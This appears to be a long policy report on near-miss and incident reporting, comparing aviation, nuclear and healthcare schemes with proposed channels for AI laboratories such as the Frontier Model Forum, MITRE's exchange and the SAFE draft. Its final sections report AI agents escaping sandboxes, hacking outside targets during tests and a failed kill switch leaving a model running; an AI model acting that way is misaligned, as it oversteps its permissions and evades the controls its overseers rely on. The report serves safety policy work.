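The FAA has accepted several limits on its powers. Its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved monitoring programme to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The U.S. Code restricts public release of airlines' safety reports, flight data and the studies based on them, unless the information is de-identified. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes an FAA order, proposed in August 2025 and since finalised, that protects material companies give the U.S. Aviation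 Safety Team from disclosure. The order does not cover reckless conduct or intentional falsification.

These rules protect only the submission. If the FAA learns the same facts from another source, its regulations in the eCFR do not protect them.

The limits kept FAA inspectors who oversee airlines from using the confidential data, and most never saw it. The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 74% of respondents who knew of ASIAS thought that access to national trends would improve oversight. The auditors asked the FAA to share trends with identities removed, so that inspectors could learn about a problem with an aircraft type without any airline being exposed. The FAA agreed, but it had first promised something similar for 2010 and had since moved the date to December 2015. The delay meant that the FAA was withholding more from its inspectors than its promise of confidentiality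 required.

### How a finding becomes an agreed measure

MITRE and the board can identify a hazard but can't make anyone fix it. For airline operations, that job falls to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. It dates from 1997, the year after a ValuJet crash and a TWA crash killed 340 people. Its original goal was to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

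FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) describes how CAST works. Members study past accidents of one kind, such as flying into high ground, and look for changes that would have prevented them. They judge which changes are feasible and agree on a "safety enhancement", a specific action for the FAA, the manufacturers, the airlines or the crews. Then they collect information on who has carried it out. By 2005 CAST's plan contained 47 enhancements.

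The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides by consensus, so a company that objects can delay a measure. Commitments are voluntary, but the companies that agree to a measure have helped write it and have said in front of their rivals that they will act. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, inspectors also check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified. They may increase surveillance of an airline that has not, though it can choose its own remedy.

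### How much of the 83% fall came from sharing

The FAA reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures this risk in full planeloads, so a crash that kills a tenth of the people on board counts as 0.1. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts 65 accidents over 23 years at 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. Because these totals are so small, one bad crash can change the result for a whole period.

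Flying was getting safer anyway. According to *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024), the chance of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has halved roughly every ten years for five decades. At that rate, half the risk for US airlines would have remained after ten years, but only 17% did. CAST's measures may explain some of the difference. But the campaign began after an exceptionally bad year, so some improvement was likely regardless, and the FAA made some of the measures compulsory, including better ground-collision alarms.

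The pooled data can explain almost none of the 83% fall. ASIAS's published timeline shows that CAST was already reporting that fall in autumn 2007, just as ASIAS began, and that the first measures based on the pooled data followed in 2009. For its first decade, CAST therefore worked mainly from past accidents, which official investigators had already examined in public. Competitors made a lot of progress by agreeing on how to respond to failures that were already public.

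The pool's own record is more modest, as the auditors found that five of the 76 enhancements since 2007 came from the confidential data. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on such data. They addressed aircraft straying from their departure routes, and no accident or incident had prompted them. Some problems took far longer to fix. At Denver, analysts and officials worked for a decade on the risk of collision between aircraft approaching parallel runways before a new approach path was introduced in 2022.

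Good data did not always lead to action either. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators concluded that the FAA had multiple opportunities to identify the risk beforehand, FedScoop reported.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators went further than the airlines by letting a common body grade them. Their system also followed a warning that had not reached other operators. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by 28 March 1979, when the same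 sequence began at another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half the core melted.

A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a US nuclear plant joined. INPO collects reports of events from the plants, identifies those that matter to other plants and sends them to all members, with recommendations for the most serious. Its inspectors later check whether each plant has acted on the recommendations, a check for which ASIAS has no equivalent.

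Teams from INPO, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, also spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executive and his peers see the grade, but the public does not. At a closed annual meeting, INPO has told the chief executives how their plants compare, which is uncomfortable for the one whose plant ranks last.

Nuclear operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure their property through a mutual company they own, so each member helps pay for the others' accidents. The company has required INPO membership and has considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. Under federal law, if an accident's damages to the public exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a cap of more than 100 million dollars per reactor. The political scientist Joseph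 Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

But peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner's most senior executives left only in 1988, after the shutdown and after INPO had then sent the company a damning assessment of its management.

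In the years after INPO was founded, unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from several per reactor a year to fewer than one. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, and utilities had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. Serious problems still went undetected. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it, although the industry had known about this kind of corrosion for years.

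After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It shares event reports and arranges reviews by engineers from other countries. Without a single regulator or common insurer behind it, the association depends more on its members' goodwill for its influence. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member before the 2011 accident. The association made its reviews more frequent afterwards.

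### Whether AI laboratories meet the same conditions

Airlines and utilities joined these arrangements partly because one company's accident hurts them all. Frightened passengers may stop flying altogether, and after Three Mile Island every reactor owner faced new rules and public hostility. Yet an accident can also send customers to a competitor. Helping a rival avoid an accident therefore pays only if the accident would cost the company more, through lost trust and tighter regulation, than the company would gain in business from that rival.

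For a utility in 1979, W was close to zero, since most had a monopoly in their own area. For an AI laboratory, it could be large. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory that would lose 110,000 dollars by reporting a near miss would also lower a rival's chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If D is 80 million dollars and W is 50 million, this adds 300,000 dollars to the value of reporting, which makes the report worthwhile. If W is 90 million, reporting costs the laboratory another 100,000 dollars.

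W is likely to be higher where companies use safety as a selling point. US airlines have long avoided advertising that they are safer than their rivals, whereas AI laboratories publish safety tests and present caution as a reason to choose their models. Rivals could easily turn shared results into advertising. A salesperson could, for example, quote the higher count for Anthropic's model in AISI's hacking challenge and leave out AISI's warning about how little the count proves. A pool for laboratories would need a rule against using its results in marketing, and a holder willing to expel any member who broke it.

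A neutral holder is easier to arrange. MITRE has already applied its model in fields other than aviation, and a non-profit or government institute could apply it to AI. The holder would have to exclude prices and product plans, because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. The material is harder to handle than flight data because the full log of an agent's run may expose unreleased capabilities or a customer's code, whereas a recording of an approach to Denver reveals little about an airline's business. With so few leading laboratories, a member might also identify another's results from a pooled figure.

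Reciprocity worked for airlines because members were, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, "among the first to receive analytical reports" and benchmarks. Many of them also fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so another company's near miss is often relevant. Laboratories build different models, and a weakness in one may not exist in another. The software around the models has more in common, including test environments, permission systems and public code libraries. A pool that began with failures in this software would give each member more that it could use. A laboratory that runs far more agents than its rivals would still give more than it received, and might prefer to learn from its own logs.

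Of the conditions for pooling failures, AI laboratories are furthest from having a regulator that can shut them down. The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate and the NRC can close a reactor, which gives operators a reason to cooperate voluntarily. No US agency licenses AI models in the same way. Insurance could supply some of the pressure, but a laboratory can operate without joining a mutual, and its rivals have no legal duty to help pay for its accidents. The laboratories that most need outside scrutiny can therefore decline to join a reporting scheme. CAST began with the step that depends least on outside pressure, studying failures already on the public record and agreeing on who would fix what.

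## How healthcare protects reports by law, and what it has learned from them

The person most likely to use a hospital's candid report against it is a patient's lawyer, and a waiver like the FAA's would not prevent that. In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, attributed tens of thousands of deaths a year to preventable medical errors. It wanted hospitals to share their mistakes voluntarily and asked Congress to keep those reports out of court. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which is the closest existing model for a legal privilege covering AI reports.

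### The path of a report under the 2005 Act

Suppose a nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials, and a colleague stops her before she injects it. She describes the near miss in her hospital's reporting software. The nurse reports to the hospital and the hospital reports to an outside receiver, so both are reporters in what follows.

That receiver is a patient safety organisation (PSO), a public or private body that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has approved and listed. Hospitals choose whether to work with one. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), by the department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports that there were 108 PSOs in 2023. Health insurers, regulators and accreditors can't be PSOs, which keeps the reports away from most of the bodies that could penalise a hospital.

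The nurse's account becomes "patient safety work product" if it could help improve care and the hospital prepares it for a PSO and sends it there. Under HHS rules, protection starts when the hospital files the account in the system it keeps for this purpose, even before sending it.

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, protects work product in two ways. Privilege means that nobody can subpoena it, demand it in a lawsuit, use it as evidence or obtain it under freedom-of-information law. Confidentiality means that the people who hold it may not disclose it, with some exceptions. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable version faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. A court can allow disclosure for a criminal case, but only after a judge has read the work product in private and decided that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to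 the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The law separately bars the hospital from dismissing the nurse or refusing her a promotion because she reported in good faith. If the hospital does either, she can sue for reinstatement and back pay. This protects only the act of reporting, so the hospital can still discipline her for the mix-up.

The PSO analyses the reports its hospitals send and advises them. It may also pass reports to a privacy centre, a contractor that removes identities before the reports enter the national Network of Patient Safety Databases. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the part of HHS that oversees the programme, has no access to the identifiable versions. The database accepts near misses and unsafe conditions as well as events that reached a patient, but only in AHRQ's Common Formats. These are standard definitions and questions, with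 extra questions for frequent events, such as falls and medication errors, and boxes for free text.

### What a patient's lawyer can still obtain

Congress did not want hospitals to hide facts that patients could already get. The Act therefore does not protect medical records, billing information, other original records, or information that exists separately from the reporting system. Sending a copy to a PSO does not make the original privileged. Courts have mostly dealt with documents that serve two purposes.

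The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2016) describes an early example. Luvetta Goff died of complications during surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital, and a nurse wrote an incident report the same day. Staff wrote all such reports in one program, which sent them to a patient safety organization (PSO) every 45 days. But Kentucky law required hospitals to keep incident reports. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court held that a report required by the state did not become privileged just because the nurse had written it in that program. Two dissenting judges would have protected everything in the system and made the hospital write a second report outside it for the family. The Department of Justice sided with the majority. According to the law firm Horty Springer's summary, *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), the Kentucky court rolled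 back its narrow reading of the privilege in 2016.

In December 2025, the same court ruled on two documents about a single fall. Marietta Jones, a patient with symptoms of liver disease, fell on her way to the bathroom and fractured her hip. She could not remember the fall, and the trial judge noted that her medical record had nothing about where or how it happened. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from the same day and a 40-page root cause analysis, a later study of what went wrong. Bisig (2025), in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, wrote for the court that Jones could have the incident report because state rules required hospitals to track incidents. The hospital could withhold the analysis, including its factual passages, because the Act has no exception for facts inside a privileged document. Jones could still seek those facts elsewhere, for example by questioning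 witnesses under oath.

Hospitals can therefore write a short factual record at once, assuming a court may see it, and keep their candid analysis in a separate document.

The rule is less reliable in Florida, where the constitution gives patients access to records of any "adverse medical incident". According to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the term includes acts that "could have caused injury", so it covers near misses. A Jacksonville hospital argued that the federal Act overrode this right for reports in its PSO system. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed in January 2017, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*. A near-miss report that is privileged in another state may therefore be open to patients in Florida. Parks's *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation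 discovery*, an article for the American Medical Association, warns that such disclosure can stifle sharing.

### Why the national database stays nearly empty

The Act has done more for individual hospitals than for the country as a whole. In 2019 the HHS inspector general found that over half of acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO, and that 80% of those hospitals thought its feedback had helped prevent further events, though this is their opinion and not a measured reduction. But only three PSOs sent anything to the national database in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year.

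Part of the problem is the reporting form. Of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals in 2023, 23 used some version of the Common Formats. The inspector general interviewed five PSOs, and four had modified the formats and the fifth did not use them, so even their own data might not be comparable. One PSO leader explained that hospitals already send data on falls to Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Medicare uses the data to adjust payments, but preventing falls takes different information, which hospitals have to collect separately.

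PSOs also get little back for the effort. AHRQ's analyses mostly describe broad trends, such as which types of event occurred, and experts told the inspector general that these were often too general to help a hospital. In the reporting decision set out earlier, the Act lowers p, the chance that someone uses a report against its author. But b, the benefit of reporting, is close to zero when a PSO sends reports to the national database, so there would be little reason to send them even if hospitals trusted the privilege completely.

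Many hospitals do not trust the legal protection. Some fear that HHS will punish them for the events they share, and state inspectors working for Medicare have asked hospitals for privileged material. Patient advocates told the inspector general that hospitals may send an event to a patient safety organization (PSO) just to keep it from the patient's family, but the inspector general did not verify this allegation.

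One of the inspector general's suggestions is that hospitals keep their reports, run the same query on them and send HHS only the results, so HHS would never hold an account of an individual event. This could work for AI laboratories that do not want to hand over logs. Hospitals would still need shared definitions, because a query for "falls" is only useful if every hospital counts the same things as falls.

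### England's reports and its "safe space"

England gave priority to the national database. From 2003, staff reported events to their own trust, the National Health Service (NHS) body that runs their hospital, and the trust sent a copy without names to the National Reporting and Learning System. By the late 2010s the system received about two million reports a year, most of them about events that did no harm. Its successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events, opened in 2021 and fully replaced it in 2024, and reports have stayed above two million a year. England has about a sixth of the population of the United States, yet it collects roughly ten times as many reports as the American database received in 2022.

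It did this without a legal privilege like the American one. A patient who sues an English trust can generally obtain the incident report, and trusts must by law tell patients about serious harm. England has the advantage of a single health service, whose managers can expect every trust to send its reports. Since 2010 trusts have also had to report events that cause severe harm or death.

The strongest English protection applies to much less material. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates a small number of national safety problems each year and does not assign blame. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, it can require people to give it information, and it must keep what it gathers confidential. This protection, known as the "safe space", took effect in October 2023. The body may disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients, or to help prosecute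 someone who obstructs its investigation.

Others who want the material, including coroners, generally have to apply to the High Court. The judge may order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh any harm from making people less willing to give information to investigators, now or in future, and any damage to efforts to make healthcare safer. The government's original bill would have given coroners access without this test, but Parliament removed that exception. The safe space does not cover the hospital's own records, so a patient can still seek them from the hospital.

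An English judge can therefore weigh a patient's need for a document against the harm of releasing it, but an American judge in a civil case cannot do so once the document counts as work product. The parties in American cases argue instead about whether it counts. The fixed American rule should be easier to predict, yet litigants in Kentucky and Florida still disputed it for a decade.

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the investigations body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and can prosecute them. One organisation would then hold both the confidential evidence and the power to punish, the arrangement that the American pilots' union distrusted in 1975.

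### How many harms hospitals notice

The HHS inspector general has studied how much patient harm hospitals' reporting systems miss. Reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients and identified cases in which care had harmed them. The inspector general then checked whether each hospital's own systems had captured those cases. The results were published in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025).

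| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Month in which the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harms traced | 293 | 299, with answers about 266 |
| Systems counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Captured | 14% | 35% (94 of 266) |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

Hospitals confirmed capturing only about a third of the events, not the half that the 2025 title might suggest. They were answering in 2023 about events from 2018, which may explain some of the unclear cases. The increase from 14% is hard to interpret because the later study counted more kinds of system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals may have become better at searching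 for harm while their staff reported no more than before.

Hospitals mostly attributed the gaps to how staff defined reportable harm. In the 2012 study, staff had not thought that 61% of the harms were reportable, and another 25% were of kinds they usually reported but had not reported this time. In the 2025 study, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications. Hospitals conceded that they should have captured 8% of the missed events, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. Fear may still have played a part, since a hospital is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that its staff were afraid to report. But staff with immunity will still not report events that they don't consider reportable. AI laboratories could have the same difficulty if their engineers come to see an agent's unrequested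 actions as normal behaviour.

Even when the law required a report, hospitals often didn't make one. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but they reported only five. Some hospitals had misread the criteria. Of the eight events that states required them to report, hospitals reported one, and two of the seven they didn't report had contributed to patients' deaths. These numbers are small, but the earlier study had found the same problem, with hospitals reporting only three of the 35 events they were required to report.

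Hospitals often took no action after capturing an event. The inspector general had enough information about 48 of the captured events to see what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to changes, such as staff training or closer monitoring.

Two decades of reporting laws have not produced a visible national improvement in the rate of harm, though harm might have risen without reporting. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed in October 2008. Ten years later the figure was 25%, but with fewer than 800 patients in each sample, the difference could easily be due to chance.

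### Fear of blame and attempts to reduce it

Staff surveys are a better guide to fear among staff than hospital administrators are. AHRQ's 2018 survey database contained answers from about 380,000 staff at 630 American hospitals. On a group of questions such as whether staff felt their mistakes were held against them, an average of 47% of answers were favourable, the lowest result among the survey's 12 topics. In the 2023 NHS staff survey, about 86% of respondents said their organisation encouraged them to report errors and near misses, but only about 60% said it treated the people involved fairly.

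*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025) suggests some reasons for such answers. Vijayan interviewed 15 biomedical laboratory workers from her own network, so the study cannot show how common their experiences are, and it has not been peer reviewed. Twelve worked in places where staff reported only serious incidents. One described a colleague who got drops of a sample containing HIV in their eyes and needed a lot of persuading to tell a supervisor because they feared a scolding. A supervisor who encouraged reports said the team took two or three years to stop seeing them as negative.

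Few studies have tested whether a non-punitive policy changes this. The best controlled evidence comes from Sue Evans and colleagues (2007), who compared hospital units in South Australia that received a package of changes with units that did not. The package included training, a one-page form, a telephone line, the option to report anonymously, and more feedback. Wards that received it gained about 60 more reports per 10,000 patient-days than the comparison wards. The researchers did not assign the units at random, and they could not separate the effect of reduced fear from that of the shorter form. They also did not measure harm to patients.

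Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England, changed its disciplinary practice more directly. After an incident, managers were to ask who had been hurt and what those people needed, instead of which rule someone had broken. Kaur and colleagues (2019) found that suspensions and dismissals fell and reports of adverse events rose. They estimated that the change saved about 1% of the trust's total costs. The study had no comparison trust, so other changes could explain some of this. The two studies make it plausible that staff report more when reporting is safer and easier, but they do not show that patients suffer less harm.

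### Too many reports to read

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in aviation and healthcare, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that healthcare had copied aviation's reporting systems but not what made them useful. Health services encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated more reports as success. In aviation, by his account, reports mattered mainly because they prompted investigations, and investigators concentrated on events that revealed something new.

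NASA's analysts screen every aviation report, but they receive only about 60,000 a year on average. Spending just 15 minutes on each of England's two million healthcare reports a year would take 500,000 hours, or about 300 people working full time. England's national team gave its closest attention to reports of death and severe harm. A near miss that could have killed someone would usually be recorded as "no harm", so many of the most useful near misses received less attention.

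Defenders of the English system can reply that the national team was never supposed to read every report. Most reports concern local problems, such as a broken bed or a short-staffed ward, and the trust is the right body to fix them. A large national collection is useful for rare events, because a pump fault that each hospital sees once in ten years can show up as a pattern within months. This is a good reason to collect many reports, but someone still has to look for the patterns. Software that sorts free text may help, and the HHS inspector general has recommended that AHRQ use AI for this.

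The NHS has since accepted part of the criticism. Its 2022 incident response framework no longer requires trusts to investigate every event above a set severity, and lets them focus where they expect to learn most.

Healthcare has also tried to copy the aviation model more completely. Connell explains that in May 2000 the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, signed an agreement with NASA to build a medical version of the aviation system. A separate federal law already protected the department's safety data from lawsuits. Writing when the system was new and NASA was running it, Connell described its reports as constructive but gave no evidence on patient harm.

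### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

Both the American privilege and the English safe space protect documents and statements. That protection sometimes does little for the person who made the mistake, as the case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, shows.

On 26 December 2017 Vaught went to fetch Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was about to have a scan. She typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet, but it was searching by generic names and listed Versed as midazolam. When she could not find it, she used an override that gave her access to more drugs, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial, gave Murphey the injection and left. Murphey stopped breathing, and died the next day.

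Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it. The hospital dismissed her within weeks and settled with the family, but did not report the error to the state, although the law required it to. Federal inspectors learned of the error from an anonymous tip in October 2018, and their findings became public the following month. Prosecutors charged Vaught in February 2019. The state nursing board, which had at first decided to take no action, reopened her case and revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

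People still disagree about whether she made an honest error or was reckless. Her defenders pointed out that overrides were routine at the hospital, where staff were dealing with delays in a new records system. Prosecutors stressed how many warnings she had passed. A fair internal review might have reached either conclusion, but neither its findings nor a non-punitive policy would have bound the prosecutor, the licensing board or the patient's family.

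The 2005 Act would not have changed much either. It can keep a hospital's analysis out of court, but prosecutors had the cabinet's electronic records, the inspectors' findings and Vaught's interview with state investigators, none of which depended on a privileged report. Nursing organisations warned that the conviction would make nurses hide their mistakes. That is a reasonable fear, but the United States has no complete count of staff reports that could show whether it came true.

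Only lawmakers can offer the protection from prosecution that Vaught's employer could not. In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal prosecution for harm they cause while providing care, except in cases of gross negligence or wanton, wilful or intentional misconduct. A prosecutor could still argue that ignoring several warnings was gross negligence, so this law might not have spared a nurse in Vaught's position from a trial.

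## Where AI laboratories can report now

In late 2026 an AI laboratory could report a near miss in several places, but no channel between companies offered a legal privilege like the 2005 Act's or a waiver like the FAA's. Companies disclosed most of the failures that became known that year in their own public statements. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ten days later Anthropic described three models that had attacked real targets during tests, as SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) recounts.

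A public statement reaches every other laboratory at once. But the company issuing it chooses which events to describe, when, and in how much detail, and can most easily leave out near misses that nobody outside has noticed. Anyone can also use the statement against the company.

### Inside the company

Near misses usually come to light because an employee sees them, so "reporter" here means a person. On 12 January 2026, OpenAI published a revised policy for staff who want to raise concerns (OpenAI, 2026).

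OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers employees, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. They may report an "AI safety concern", meaning any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include unsafe model behaviour and inadequate safeguards. A near miss qualifies because the definition does not require harm to have occurred.

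The policy defines misconduct separately, mainly as a breach of law, regulation or company policy. An engineer can therefore report that an agent tried to delete a customer's files without accusing a colleague. The policy counts retaliation as misconduct and defines it as adverse action against people for exercising their rights. This protects the engineer for reporting, much as the 2005 Act protects a nurse. But if she caused the near miss herself by mistyping a firewall rule, the definition would not clearly stop a manager from disciplining her for the typo.

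OpenAI presents the policy as protection for staff who make legally protected disclosures. That sounds serious, so an engineer may hesitate to use it to report an agent that did something odd but harmless. The South Australian hospitals that increased reporting did so partly with a one-page form, and a laboratory would probably need something equally simple to collect reports of minor events.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a narrower channel, for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of that policy. But an agent can misbehave badly without anyone at the company breaking a policy. California law also requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, though only for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law.

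Lessons do not reach other laboratories through any of these channels. The company has to share them itself, so from here on "reporter" means the company.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share safety information with one another.

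NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards institute, lists what the Forum shares:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in a model that someone could exploit, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safety training)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it
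- capabilities of concern, such as advanced hacking skills

Some near misses don't fit these categories well. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of September's events, describes an automated kill switch that failed, leaving a model running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Any laboratory with a similar switch could use the details, but the problem came from the controls around the model, not from the model itself, an attacker or a dangerous skill.

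The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The slides advise designers to ensure that sharing information does not accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. If a law gave a company a few days to report an incident after learning of it, a message to the other members would be dated proof of what the company knew, and its lawyers would want to read the message before anyone sent it. Keeping information sharing separate from mandatory reporting lets engineers talk more freely. However, a private agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and it can't prevent a court from ordering one of them to produce its messages.

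### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

In October 2024 MITRE, which also holds the airlines' pooled data, opened AI Incident Sharing, an exchange for reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised data on other incidents.

This resembles the contributors-only access in the reporting decision described earlier, but the benefit is uncertain because MITRE promises only to consider each organisation.

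The exchange is better suited to companies that use AI than to laboratories that train it. MITRE built the wider project around its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Participants included banks, security firms, a hospital group and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The exchange is not an obvious place to report an agent that breaks out of a laboratory's own test, with no attacker involved and before any customer has used the agent.

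### The draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange

Such agents are the main subject of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed on 27 July 2026, published a draft for comment on 4 August. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat developed it with other members. One of these companies had just been the victim of the kind of event that SAFE would investigate.

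The draft's principles are confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt warnings to the organisations they affect, and analysis that looks for lessons rather than blame. Reviews would cover the whole system around an agent, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operators and outside suppliers. SAFE would make evidence-based recommendations that others can carry out and check. The same rules would apply to proprietary models and to open models, which anyone can download.

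Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the events that members would agree to report. They would do so when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

They would also report certain near misses. Companies can choose whether to join, but those that join must report, whereas reporting to NASA is voluntary.

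Under the draft, intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a member must report an attack on a real company even if everyone believed the target was a simulation. This matters in cases like the one Anthropic disclosed in July, where a configuration error had left its test environments connected to the internet. The target suffers the same damage whatever anyone believed. If a mistaken belief removed the duty to report, each company would also have to decide for itself what its agent had "believed" from transcripts that can be read in more than one way.

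Aviation considers intent after a report is filed. A pilot may report a deliberate violation to NASA, but the FAA won't waive the penalty for it. SAFE offers no such waiver, so intent matters only in explaining what went wrong.

For the third type of event, the duty to report still depends on when the operator became suspicious. A laboratory that watches its agents closely will become suspicious sooner and have more to report than one that rarely looks.

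### The evidence that members would keep

Members would preserve the prompts an agent received, the trace of its steps, its calls to outside tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. *What the evidence list actually defines*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells AI agents, counts nine categories of evidence, including the moments when a person approved an action. With these records, an investigator can find out whether an agent stole a password or read it in a file that somebody had left open, two problems that need different remedies.

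Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can monitor everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. He also said SAFE was modelled on NASA's reporting system. But NASA's analysts work mainly from written reports, while airlines use flight-data monitoring to detect events that nobody chose to report. SAFE would combine written reports with recorded data, which would give investigators more information but also create more material that a company may not want to hand over.

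TinyFish objects that a list of required evidence also determines which events people recognise as incidents. This could be a problem for near misses. If an engineer reads an agent's plan, dislikes it and cancels the run before it starts, there is no tool call to preserve. Her account may be the only evidence, and SAFE would need to accept it.

### What SAFE would send back

Suppose three companies each report that a test agent reached the internet through a server meant only for downloading software. Each company might think its own case was a one-off. SAFE's analysts could spot the shared cause and publish a safer configuration for such servers, a test of whether an agent can get out through them, and a rule for detecting agents that have. The Linux Foundation lists all three kinds of product as possibilities, along with machine-readable policies and guidance on responding to incidents.

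If SAFE managed this, it would go further than NASA, which sends an alert and leaves others to design the fix. A laboratory could run a published test the same afternoon. A broad trend such as "sandbox failures are increasing" would be of little use to it, and American hospitals found trends of this kind too general to help them.

### Who would control it

Model developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation promises that governance will be independent and that no single vendor or part of the industry will control the findings.

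Gabriel Accascina, the pilot whose radio mix-up was described earlier, points out in CircleID that this leaves out the equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. Several of the drafters sell security products and could gain from a recommendation to buy more protection. He wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define incident categories without seeing confidential reports. He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company concerned could correct errors, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

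A private receiver can still work. Airlines trust MITRE with their data, and it isn't a government agency either. But MITRE doesn't compete with the airlines or sell them aircraft, and SAFE would need a data holder about as independent of its members.

### Reporting without legal protection

SAFE offers no safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could ask for the records that members preserve.

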